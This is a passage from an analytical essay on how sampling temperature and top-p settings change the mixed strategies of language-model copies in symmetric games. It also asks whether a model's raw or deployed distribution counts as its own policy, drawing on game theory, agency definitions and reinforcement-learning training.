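In the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, a copy that cooperates loses one point and gives the other copy two. If both cooperate with the deployed probability p, each loses p points on average and receives 2p, for a net payoff of p, so the pair does best when p = 1. Lowering the temperature strengthens whichever leaning the weights already have, so it raises the payoff for copies that lean toward cooperating and reduces it for copies that lean toward defecting. Copies with a raw cooperation rate of 70% earn an average of 0.604 points each at T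 = 2, 0.70 at T = 1, 0.845 at T = 0.5 and 1 under greedy decoding (T = 0). Copies with a raw rate of 30% earn 0.396 at T = 2, 0.155 at T = 0.5 and 0 under greedy decoding.

If the raw distribution puts all its probability on one action, no temperature or top-p setting changes what the copies do. But softmax never quite produces such a distribution, and temperature can noticeably change a nearly pure policy. Copies that cooperate 99% of the time at T = 1 cooperate only 90.9% of the time at T = 2.

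Copies at different temperatures don't share the gains equally. Suppose two copies have the same raw rate of 70%, but one operator runs the first at T = 0.5 and another runs the second at T = 2. The first cooperates 84.5% of the time and earns 0.36 points on average; the second cooperates 60.4% of the time and earns 1.09. The weights are identical, so the second copy earns more only because its operator chose a higher temperature.

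The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter considered shared probabilities of this kind long before language models existed. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that perfectly rational players in a symmetric game will reason alike, so each should ask which policy is best if everybody adopts it. (Decision theorists disagree about whether that is the right question for a single player, but the sums are the same whoever is right.) In his version, mutual cooperation pays $3 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector takes $5 and leaves the cooperator nothing. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects

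$$1 + 3p - p^2$$

dollars, which keeps rising until p reaches 1. Hofstadter put this game to twenty friends, each playing against all nineteen others. One of them, Chris Morgan, could not decide and flipped a coin. If all twenty had done the same, they would have averaged $42.75 each. Universal cooperation would have paid them $57 and universal defection $19.

Raising the lone defector's reward can make a mix the best shared policy, even in a prisoner's dilemma. If that reward rises from 2 to 5 in the points game, the expected payoff becomes 4p − 3p², which peaks at p = 2/3. Copies that cooperate two times in three then earn 1.33 points each, while copies that always cooperate earn only 1. This happens whenever one defector and one cooperator together earn more than two cooperators do. Lowering the temperature to 0 would then make the copies always cooperate and reduce their earnings by a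 quarter.

### Two copies, two jobs

Some games reward copies only for acting differently. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, imagine two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If both taxis go to the same place, one group is stranded. The example applies to any agents that run the same code or share learned weights, so it fits copies of a language model well.

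If two copies each independently pick the first job with probability p, they cover both jobs with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, where they succeed 50% of the time. Emmons and colleagues point out that neither copy can improve on this alone, because when one chooses by a fair coin toss, the other's choice doesn't affect the chance that they differ.

An even split has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so the split stays even at both T = 0.1 and T = 10. Under greedy decoding it fails, because identical software given identical scores will normally break the tie the same way for both copies, and they will always pick the same job. If the raw odds are only slightly uneven, the success rate falls little until the temperature gets very low. With a 51–49 split, the copies still pick different jobs 48.1% of the time at T = 0.1.

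Copies with a 70–30 split are more sensitive, and they need the opposite adjustment from the one that helped them in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Temperature | Prisoner's dilemma: points per copy | Two jobs: chance of covering both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.604 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 42.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 26.2% |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0% |

The best temperature depends on the game, so an operator who sets one temperature for a model that will play both has to accept a worse result in one of them.

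Operators also can't beat 50% by giving the two copies different temperatures. That would require one copy to lean towards the first job and the other towards the second. In a one-token choice, temperature can strengthen or weaken a leaning but never reverse it, so two copies with the same raw odds always lean the same way. Emmons and colleagues find that mixed solutions of this kind are generally unstable, in that the players could do better by departing from them together in opposite directions. The obvious way to get two copies of a language model to do this is through the prompt, for example by telling one run that it is taxi 1 and the other that it is taxi 2.

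### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma requires a mix far from even. A trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram, but pays only if exactly one of them does. The players may not communicate or find out who the others are.

The pure policies are hopeless here. If all twenty follow the same one, either twenty telegrams arrive or none. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. If each replies with probability p, the chance of exactly one telegram is

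$$20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}$$

because any of the twenty could be the one who replies while the other nineteen hold back. The best rate is 1/20, which succeeds 37.7% of the time and gives each player a chance of just under 2% of winning the billion.

Suppose twenty copies of a model have exactly the right raw distribution, with 5% on "Send" and 95% on "Wait". Temperature turns the odds of 1 to 19 into something quite different:

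| Setting | Chance that a given copy sends | Nobody sends | Exactly one sends | Several send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no cut-off | 5.0% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 26.4% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.28% | 94.6% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| T = 2 | 18.7% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% |
| T = 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Halving or doubling the temperature makes the policy much less effective. At T = 0.5 the copies almost always stay silent, and at T = 2 they nearly always interfere with one another. Halving the temperature lowers the sending rate from 5% to 0.28%, which cuts the copies' chances of success by a factor of seven. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving the cooperation rate from 70% to 84.5% raised their earnings by only about a fifth, although it is the larger change by the distance measure that Mattei and Loureiro use (0.057 against 0.040).

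Changing the settings hurts larger groups more. For 100 copies the best rate is 1%, which succeeds 37.0% of the time at T = 1, but only 1.0% at T = 0.5 and 0.07% at T = 2. A top-p of 0.99, the value that Anthropic fixes for Claude Fable 5.1, would not affect the 5% action in the twenty-copy game, but in a one-token choice among 100 copies it would remove the 1% action and guarantee failure.

Different raw odds could offset a known temperature. A raw sending rate of 18.7% becomes 5% at T = 0.5, and a raw rate of 0.28% becomes 5% at T = 2, but no raw rate gives 5% at T = 0. A model with a raw rate chosen for T = 0.5 but run at T = 1 would send 18.7% of the time and succeed in only 7.4% of games.

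Hofstadter also argues that a player who would send the telegram despite a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die, even though staying silent leaves that player no chance of winning. For anyone who doubts their own willpower, he imagines a button that rolls a simulated die and then irrevocably sends the name or doesn't. A sampler works much like that button when the choice takes a single token, because the draw itself produces the action and leaves no step at which the model could change it.

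A safe alternative can make a pure policy best again, even for a large group. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. If all ten choose a, the team earns 1. If one chooses b and the other nine choose c, it earns very slightly more. Anything else earns nothing. If the robots can't be told apart, their best attempt at the second arrangement is for each to choose b with probability 10% and c otherwise. This succeeds only 38.7% of the time, so they should all choose a. Even a small chance that each robot deviates then makes it much less likely that all ten choose a. If each robot's raw distribution puts 95% on a and 2.5% on each of the others, all ten choose a in 59.9% of games at T = 1, 98.6% at T = 0.5 and only 6.0% at T = 2.

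### Which rates survive a change of temperature

The three games differ because the log-odds rule divides the log-odds by T, which leaves them unchanged at every T only if they are zero or infinite. With two actions, the only rates that stay the same at every temperature above 0 are therefore 0, one half and 1. With more tokens, a distribution stays the same only if it gives equal probability to every token in some set and none to the rest, and any change in temperature alters all other distributions.

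If the best shared policy is pure, copies that already follow it lose nothing when the temperature changes, and copies that only lean towards it gain from a lower temperature. If the best policy is an even split, the raw and deployed distributions agree at any positive temperature, as long as no cut-off applies. In both cases, it may make little practical difference which distribution counts as the model's policy. It can matter for an uneven mix, because changing the temperature changes the probabilities. Ordinary games can call for such a mix. A prisoner's dilemma does if the temptation is large enough, and so does one side of Foster's matching-pennies game whenever the large prize is more than double the base prize. As expected from the rule, Foster found that higher temperatures moved the models' choices towards one half, whether or not that was the equilibrium.

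A copy's forecast of what the other copies will do also depends on which distribution it attributes to them. If one of the twenty copies in the Platonia dilemma estimates the chance that none of the other nineteen will send a telegram, it gets 37.7% using the raw distribution and 94.9% using the distribution deployed at T = 0.5.

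## What makes a mixed strategy a player's own choice?

Game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy is. Some think it describes a player who chooses at random, for example by tossing a coin, while others think it describes opponents' uncertainty about a player who doesn't randomize. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein survey the main interpretations in lecture notes drawn from their textbook and find problems with most of them. Whether an operator's control of the temperature stops a language model from having a mixed strategy depends on the interpretation. None of these theorists was writing about language models, so the conclusions about temperature are extensions of their accounts.

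### A deliberate gamble

Under what Osborne and Rubinstein call the naive interpretation, a player deliberately uses a random device to choose an action. They accept that poker players bluff at random and governments audit taxpayers at random, but they object that equilibrium theory leaves out the reason. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, heads and tails give a player the same expected payoff, so the player has no reason to randomize. A tax authority does have a reason, because it wants taxpayers to know how often it audits and it prefers some audit rates to others.

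On this interpretation, a mixed strategy is the player's own if the player picked the odds. The device can belong to someone else, as when a gambler uses the casino's dice. In a one-token choice, a model that knew the temperature could pick the final odds by adjusting its raw odds to offset it. The operator's temperature rules out a deliberate mix if the model doesn't know the setting or can't make that adjustment. Greedy decoding always rules out a deliberate mix in a one-token choice, because no raw odds can offset it.

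### Frequencies in a population

A mixed strategy can also describe a large population in which each member takes one action. Osborne treats a population in which a fraction p of the members take an action as equivalent to one in which every member takes it with probability p. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that this interpretation suits animals and even flowers, because it doesn't require any organism to choose.

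Temperature is not an obstacle here, because the population consists of the model's deployed runs. If the raw cooperation rate is 70%, and half the runs use T = 0.5 and half use T = 2, the population cooperates 72.5% of the time, although no single run has that rate.

But an equilibrium also needs something that keeps the frequencies stable. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a game in which two partners want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If one insists and the other gives way, the insister gets 2 points and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. Evolution would keep the share of insisters at two thirds, because above that level they meet each other too often and do worse than those who give way.

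Suppose that copies of a model have this raw rate and an operator runs them at T = 2. The share that insists falls to 58.6%, and insisting now earns 0.83 points on average, against 0.59 for giving way. In a biological population, insisters would multiply until they made up two thirds again. Game payoffs don't stabilize the mix among copies of a model in this way. The rate stays at 58.6% unless someone retrains the model or changes the temperature, and publishers who recommend temperatures mostly do so to prevent repetition.

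### Private reasons

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how players' choices could look random even though the players don't randomize. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes the randomness in his account as coming from individual differences that only the player knows about. Game theorists call this purification, because it replaces a mixed strategy with pure choices that depend on private information.

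In a game from Osborne and Rubinstein's notes, two players each pick A or B. Player 2 pays player 1 two points if both pick A, one point if both pick B, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each picks A one time in three. Suppose each player also gets a private bonus or penalty for picking A, equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1 points. Player 1 should then pick A whenever its bonus exceeds 0.031 points, and player 2 whenever its bonus exceeds 0.035. Player 1 picks A 34.5% of the time and player 2 picks it 32.3% of the time. If the bonuses are ten times smaller, the rates are 33.4% and 33.2%. Each player almost always has a strictly better choice and takes it, but neither can predict the other's choice because the bonuses are private.

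Copies of a model that receive the same prompt have no private differences until the sampler creates some. Sampling from softmax at temperature T gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random amount to each score and taking the highest total, where the random amounts come from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, scaled by T. We could describe these random amounts as each copy's whims, with the temperature controlling their size. But they are added after the weights have been used to compute the scores, so that computation can't take them into account.

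A copy that reasons before answering is closer to Harsanyi's player. The reasoning it samples becomes part of the input that the model uses to compute the probabilities of its final answer. One copy may cooperate because of an argument that, by chance, appeared in its reasoning but not in another copy's.

Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that deliberate behaviour depends on factors the player regards as irrelevant. They also find the resulting predictions fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on his breakfast, the price of eggs can change how often he makes each decision. On this interpretation, a model can have a mixed strategy at a temperature someone else chose, but temperature is rather like the price of eggs, since that person can change the odds without giving the model a new reason to act differently.

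### Other players' uncertainty

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995), each player picks one definite action, and the player's mixed strategy describes what the other players believe about that pick. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that in a two-player game, if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes, then their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

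The proof has two players, whom Aumann and Brandenburger call Rowena and Colin. If Colin knows what Rowena expects him to do and knows that she is rational, then any action he thinks she might take must be a best reply to those expectations. The same holds for Rowena's beliefs about Colin. Each player's belief therefore gives positive probability only to the other's best replies, which is what an equilibrium requires.

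An opponent who has never seen a model's scores can be uncertain about what it will do at any temperature, even under greedy decoding. But random sampling can undermine the assumption that players are rational. A textbook player never cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, yet an observer who knows the probabilities a copy of the model samples from may correctly expect it to cooperate 70% of the time. That belief is accurate, but on the standard analysis it isn't part of an equilibrium.

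With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger assumptions. The players must start from a common set of probabilities, and their beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If twenty copies in the Platonia dilemma each guessed a different temperature, they would disagree about how likely a given copy was to send a telegram, so they would not meet these conditions. On this interpretation, it makes little sense to ask whether a player chose its own mix, because the mix consists of other players' beliefs.

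### Noise that nobody chose

Players can also act randomly because they make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, model players who are more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, but don't always choose the best one. In a quantal response equilibrium, the players also expect this of each other, and their expectations match how often each action actually occurs. Goeree and colleagues give the most common version for two actions with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂:

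$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\lambda\pi_1}}{e^{\lambda\pi_1}+e^{\lambda\pi_2}}$$

The number λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player picks each action with equal probability, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always picking the better action. This rule is softmax with payoffs in place of scores and λ in place of 1/T.

A model's scores are not payoffs, however, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other copy does, so a player who follows the formula cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^λ). That is 37.8% at λ = 0.5, 26.9% at λ = 1 and 11.9% at λ = 2, and it never exceeds one half. A model that cooperates 70% of the time therefore can't be a self-interested player who makes mistakes of this kind, whatever the value of λ. It may give weight to the other copy's points, treat the other copy's choice as linked to its own,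 or not be responding to the payoffs at all.

Critics have objected that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour if the errors can take any form. Goeree and colleagues reply that the theory is testable under the usual assumption that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. Players must then choose the better of two actions at least half the time, but people don't always do so. Osborne and Rubinstein report experiments with the A-or-B game in which 65% of 2,049 people in player 1's position picked A, while 82% of 1,780 people in player 2's position picked B. Against those opponents, A earned 0.36 points on average and B earned 0.82, so most people in player 1's position picked the worse action.

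Goeree and colleagues allow that the noise may come from limits on the player's rationality or from influences on the choice that an outside observer can't see. The formula is the same in both cases, but whether the mix is the player's own depends on the source, because a hidden influence may be a preference the player would defend, while limited rationality leads to slips the player would rather avoid.

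Some economists go further and let the player decide how many slips to make. van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, assume that players can, with some effort, control how likely they are to carry out the strategy they intended. van Damme (1991), in *Control Costs*, notes a model by Beja in which a player chooses both a target strategy and a "desired" rate of error. Mattsson and Weibull, in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000), show that one way of pricing the effort produces the softmax formula. According to Costain (2015), in *Control costs & bargaining*, this happens when the cost depends on relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With n actions, the player chooses the probabilities p_i that maximise

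$$\sum_i p_i\pi_i \;-\; \kappa\sum_i p_i\ln(n\,p_i)$$

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second measures how far the probabilities are from equal, and κ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Solving for the best probabilities gives softmax with κ as the temperature.

If two actions are worth 1 point and 0 points and κ = 1, a player who always picks the better action earns 1 but loses 0.69 to the penalty for precision, leaving 0.31. Tossing a fair coin incurs no penalty and earns 0.50 on average. The player does best by picking the better action 73.1% of the time, which leaves 0.62 after the penalty. This player has in a sense chosen to make mistakes 26.9% of the time, but didn't choose the penalty that made those mistakes worthwhile.

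The sampler doesn't make precise choices harder for a model, so temperature doesn't work like this control cost. If it did, the model would share responsibility for its noise with the operator who set the temperature. A model that scores "Cooperate" 10 points above "Defect" will defect about once in 22,000 runs at T = 1 and once in 150 at T = 2, but producing those scores takes no more computation than producing nearly equal ones. So a raw split of 70 to 30 doesn't show that the model was saving effort. Anthropic's effort setting is closer to a control cost, since longer reasoning uses more computing power, but there the operator decides how much to use.

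### A bent coin and three tests

These theorists' arguments suggest three things to check when judging whether a mix belongs to a player: whether the mix responds to the player's reasons, whether the player can change it, and whether the player knows what it is. None of the theorists offers a test for this.

Imagine a person who can't decide whether to cooperate. They give an assistant a coin to toss, with instructions to cooperate on heads. The coin is bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time, but the person doesn't know that it is bent towards heads.

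The decision to use a coin depends on the person's reasons. If the stakes suddenly rose, they might reverse that decision and choose for themselves. The 80% doesn't depend on anything they care about, since the coin would be just as biased if cooperating became twice as valuable.

Responsiveness is an imperfect test, because a rational player who mixes can appear to ignore its own interests. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a guard who may sleep on duty and an officer who may inspect. In equilibrium the guard sleeps half the time. If the punishment for sleeping becomes harsher, the guard still sleeps half the time, and the officer inspects less often. But if the officer's payoff for catching a sleeping guard rises from 1 point to 9, the guard sleeps only 10% of the time. The guard's probabilities have to leave the officer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so they depend on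 the officer's payoffs. A fairer test is whether a player's probabilities change when changing them would benefit the player.

The person with the coin can also change the odds, even without knowing the bias. They can tell the assistant to toss twice, cooperate on heads then tails, defect on tails then heads, and start again if the tosses match. Those two sequences are equally likely whatever the bias (16% each with this coin), so the person gets an even mix. A player can therefore control a mix without knowing the device's bias.

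In the original story, the person chose to gamble but didn't choose the odds. Suppose the assistant then reveals the 80%. If the person can still withdraw the instruction and leaves it in place, it seems fair to call the 80–20 mix their choice. If they can't withdraw it, they know the odds but have no more control over them than before. Control therefore seems to matter most, although the person needs knowledge to use it for any particular purpose.

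A language model has less control than this person in one way, because every token passes through the sampler and the model never chose that arrangement. It has more control in another way, because when its scores are far enough apart, the sampler almost always picks the top-scoring token. Experiments would have to show whether real models can adjust their odds on purpose, but in principle a model that knew the temperature and allowed for it would pass all three tests, even though an operator had set the temperature.

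### Would the agent adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent using a test close to the first one. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, slippery ice acts much like a sampler. A mouse stands on the ice between two squares and chooses left or right. It reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70% of the time. The mouse's policy is "go right", and the 75–25 split between the squares comes from the ice. The ice still affects the policy, because the mouse takes it into account. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually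 slid the wrong way, a mouse that knew this would choose left.

A smaller change in the ice, from 75% to 60%, wouldn't alter the mouse's choice, because going right would still be better. Similarly, a copy that leans towards cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma has no reason to lean towards defecting when the temperature rises, so a failure to adapt wouldn't reveal much. The Platonia dilemma would be a better test, because a copy there has to change its raw odds when the temperature changes to keep sending telegrams at the best rate.

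Kenton and colleagues also discuss a system whose decisions a human can override before they take effect. An agent that knows how the overriding works will generally do better by allowing for it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from changes made afterwards, which it can't. A temperature change that the operator doesn't tell the model about is of the second kind. With the weights and prompt fixed, the model's scores for the first token are the same at T = 0.5 and T = 2. Scores for later tokens may differ, but only because the sampler has chosen different tokens before them.

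So the weights don't adapt to a temperature they have no information about. Kenton and colleagues say something similar about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. After training, the policy is frozen and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so in general it isn't an agent. The policy together with its training process is one, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They say the same of a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. This leaves open whether training adapts a model to a particular temperature.

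Unlike a thermostat, a language model can be told things. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human, in ordinary language, that the consequences of an action have changed. An operator can do the same for a model by putting the new payoffs or the temperature in the prompt. If the model's probabilities then shift in a useful direction, it seems to meet the definition even though its weights are frozen. A model could well adapt to payoffs but not to temperature, because a prompt about a game will normally state the payoffs and leave out the temperature.

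### Where the agent ends

All of this assumes we know which parts of the system make up the player. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, their method labels its effects as decisions. In a diagram with only the prompt and the final answer, the answer would be the decision, and the sampler would be hidden inside it. Including separate variables for the scores and the sampler would let us treat the sampler as part of the environment, like the ice.

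Some diagrams are still better than others. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system with a critic that scores each possible action and an actor that picks an action by following those scores. They accept both a diagram with two agents and a coarser one that treats the whole system as a single agent. But they reject a diagram in which only the critic is an agent, because it leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. A model and its sampler clearly resemble this system, especially under greedy decoding, although an ordinary sampler follows fixed rules and wouldn't count as an agent by itself.

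There are at least three plausible places to draw the line for a language model:

| The agent is | Its mix is | The temperature is |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | The raw distribution, if it has a mix | Part of the environment |
| The weights plus the sampler | The deployed distribution | Part of the agent, often set by someone else |
| The deployed product | The odds of the final action, after any retries or votes | One of the product's own settings |

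The argument for treating the weights alone as the agent is that training produced them and all copies share them. The sampler is a short piece of code that could work with any model. If the sampler were part of the agent, an operator who changed the temperature from 0.7 to 0.8 would replace one agent with another, which sounds absurd.

A language model's weights produce only scores, and someone has to choose a temperature to turn them into probabilities. The raw distribution uses T = 1, which seems natural because it leaves the scores unchanged. If a developer halved every score in the network's last step and ran the model at T = 0.5, it would behave exactly as it did before at T = 1, but its raw distribution would be different. So anyone who says that the raw distribution is the model's own policy needs a reason to favour T = 1 that doesn't depend on how the developer scaled the scores.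 How the developer trained the model might provide one.

Counting the sampler as part of the agent avoids this problem, since the deployed distribution is the same in both versions. It also fits the usual mathematics. In the games that Kenton and colleagues study, a decision rule is a fixed function of the available information and random noise, so the randomness is part of the rule. The weights and the sampler together are also the smallest system that acts, and they are hard to separate when a model reasons before it answers, because each sampled token affects the scores for later tokens. Somebody else may control part of this agent, but that objection doesn't rule out this view, since people don't choose how impulsive they are either, and we still treat their impulsive acts as theirs. The comparison is limited, though, because an open model's temperature can change with each new deployer,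 while a person's impulsiveness doesn't change with each new employer.

The deployed product includes the operator's instructions and any rule for rerunning the model. Anyone who deals with the product faces its final odds, which can differ from those of a single run if, for example, the operator runs the model five times and uses the majority answer. The product also passes the ownership tests most easily, provided that it includes the people who run it. They can count how often it cooperates and change its settings, and they have reasons to prefer some rates to others. Similarly, the tax authority owns its audit rate even if a clerk draws the names. The drawback is that this makes the business the player, while the model only makes the draws, as the clerk does.

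The best place to draw the line between a model and its surroundings may differ between models. Businesses run the same open weights at many temperatures, so it is natural to treat the weights and the sampler as separate. Anthropic both trains Claude Fable 5.1 and fixes its sampler settings, so it is harder to argue that the sampler is only part of that model's surroundings.

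## Is the raw distribution a forecast or a policy?

A developer can rescale a model's scores without changing its behaviour, so the scores alone give no reason to favour T = 1. The model's training may give one. Developers first train nearly every language model to predict text, and after this training alone, the raw distribution is a forecast of what an author would write next. Most developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes the distribution more like a policy. But reinforcement learning shapes the distribution the developer sampled from during training, which may be neither the raw distribution nor the one an operator deploys.

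### What prediction training rewards

In prediction training, the software takes a passage that somebody wrote and computes the model's probabilities for the next token, at T = 1. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the author actually used. Suppose authors in some context write "Cooperate" with frequency q and "Defect" the rest of the time, while the model gives "Cooperate" a probability of r. The average loss is

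$$-q\ln r-(1-q)\ln(1-r)$$

which is lowest when r equals q. If q is 70%, a model that gives 70% has an average loss of 0.611. Giving 50% raises the loss to 0.693, and giving 90% raises it to 0.765. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster does best by reporting the true frequency.

A model trained this way gives "Cooperate" a 70% probability only because authors wrote it 70% of the time, since the rule does not reward cooperating. The probability is a forecast, like a meteorologist's 70% chance of rain, and not a plan to cooperate 70% of the time.

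The 70% may not be any author's mixed strategy either. Perhaps 70% of the authors always cooperate and the rest always defect, or perhaps every author cooperates 70% of the time. The best forecast of an author's first move is the same in both cases. But once an author has cooperated, the probability that they cooperate again is 100% in the first case and still 70% in the second. The 70% describes a reader's uncertainty about what an author will do, much as a mixed strategy, on one account, consists of other players' beliefs.

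Prediction training gives special status to the temperature at which it compares the model's probabilities with real text. If a developer halved every score and computed the loss at T = 0.5, training would produce the same accurate probabilities at T = 0.5. At any other temperature, an uneven forecast is wrong. For example, the 70% model was trained at T = 1, and when sampled at T = 0.5 it cooperates 84.5% of the time, more often than the authors it learned from. T = 1 is therefore the right temperature for a forecast, but a forecast of what those authors would do is still not the model's plan for its own actions.

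Some defenders of this reading hold that sampling is not part of the model. They say the model only predicts the next piece of text, spreading its probability over every continuation that is still plausible. Other software then picks one token and feeds it back as if somebody had written it. On this view, temperature is no more a part of the model than a gambler's stake is part of the weather forecast he bets on.

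The argument has exceptions. Training text now includes a lot of writing by language models, so a model can learn to recognise sampled text and predict how it will continue. That prediction is still a forecast about some sampler, and it doesn't cover how the software will draw the model's own next token. Tuned models, which developers have trained further to be useful assistants, are a bigger exception. They tend to concentrate probability on one token instead of spreading it across tokens in proportion to how likely authors are to write each one, so their probabilities look more like a choice.

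Even for an untuned model, the comparison with a meteorologist is imperfect, because a sampled "Cooperate" can be a move in a game, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't cause rain.

### Twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) count the sampler as part of what they call the simulator, along with the base model (one trained only on prediction) and the user interface. They distinguish the simulator from the characters it can play.

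Their main example is a game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without having picked an object. If the person gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the second reply will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. That couldn't happen if the chatbot had chosen one at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that turns a reduced version of the game into a classroom demonstration.

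A model that gives "Cooperate" a 70% probability is in a similar position. It has made no hidden decision before the draw, and regenerating the answer will produce "Defect" 30% of the time. However, regenerating only shows this at a positive temperature. Under greedy decoding, the chatbot would normally name the same object every time, even though it would not have committed to that object any earlier in the game. Getting the same answer repeatedly can therefore make a model look more committed than it was.

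Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a monologue hidden from the user. Written reasoning can likewise commit a model to a move in a game. Once the model has written that it will cooperate, the final "Cooperate" may be nearly certain, and most of the randomness lies in sampling the text that led to that sentence.

Shanahan and colleagues count sampling as part of the simulator but don't treat the resulting distribution as the simulator's policy. They argue that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or preferences, and that the base model has no authentic voice. A character may have a policy, but the simulator only generates a distribution over characters. On this account, neither the raw nor the deployed distribution is the model's own policy. However, they limit the account to base models and say that the distinction between simulator and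 character may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning replaces the author's text with a reward. The software samples answers from the model, a person or program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models, try to maximise the expected reward:

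$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y is a sampled answer, π_θ is the distribution it came from and R(y) is its reward. Training changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where b is a baseline, often the average reward, that reduces noise. The difference R(y) − b is the answer's advantage. In the group-based method that Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, study, the software samples several answers to each prompt and compares each with the group's average. If six of eight answers cooperate, and cooperating earns 1 point and defecting 0, the average is 0.75. Each cooperating answer has an advantage of +0.25 and each defecting answer has −0.75.

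With these rewards, J equals the probability of cooperating, so training to maximize J raises that probability until it reaches 100%. If authors cooperate 70% of the time, prediction training instead has a target of 70%.

The expectation in J runs over sampled answers, so an answer the sampler can't produce never earns a reward. If the developer samples at temperature T, training improves the distribution at that temperature. Suppose a developer trains twenty copies on the Platonia dilemma at T = 0.5 and rewards all of them whenever exactly one sends a telegram. Successful training would bring the sending rate to 5% at T = 0.5, which requires a raw rate of 18.7%. Anyone who treated the raw distribution as the learned policy would conclude that the model sends nearly four times too often.

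### When training samples from one distribution and updates another

This example assumes that the training software computes π_θ with the same settings used for sampling. Often, though, one program generates the answers and another updates the weights. Wang and colleagues report that the first often applies a temperature or cut-off that the second leaves out, which they call sampler mismatch.

They show what happens when every advantage shifts by the same amount c. Write μ for the distribution the answers came from, π for the one the updating program uses, and η for the size of the training step. On average, the scores at that position move by

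$$\eta c(\mu-\pi)$$

If the two distributions match, this is zero. In the running example with top-p at 0.9, the sampler never picks "Well", but the updating program still gives it 9.0%. A positive shift therefore raises the scores of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and lowers the score of "Well", even though no reward was ever computed for an answer that began with it. A negative shift raises the score of "Well".

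Such shifts can arise even when the advantages in a group sum to zero. If long answers fail more often, the negative advantages apply to more tokens, so the average advantage per token is negative. Wang and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, when the sampler uses a cut-off or a temperature below 1, a positive shift makes the distribution less random and a negative shift makes it more random. A temperature above 1 reverses both effects.

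They tested this on a model with two billion parameters. With cut-offs on, excluding overlong answers from training made the model less random, while counting them as failures made it more random. With exact sampling, the two rules had indistinguishable effects. On a larger model, applying the sampler's cut-offs in the updating program too raised accuracy on unseen problems by 8.8 percentage points after ten steps. But *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that cut-offs barely affected its baseline method, so the effect seems to depend on the training set-up.

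Engineers can remove the mismatch by changing either the sampler or the updating program. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026) use T = 1 with every cut-off disabled, so training improves the raw distribution. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and MAI-Thinking-1 kept the sampler's cut-offs and applied them in the updating program too, so training improved the truncated distribution. If the mismatch comes from temperature, the updating program can divide the scores by the sampling temperature. Engineers make these changes to keep training stable, but each one also determines which distribution the training treats as the policy.

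### Training temperatures and later settings

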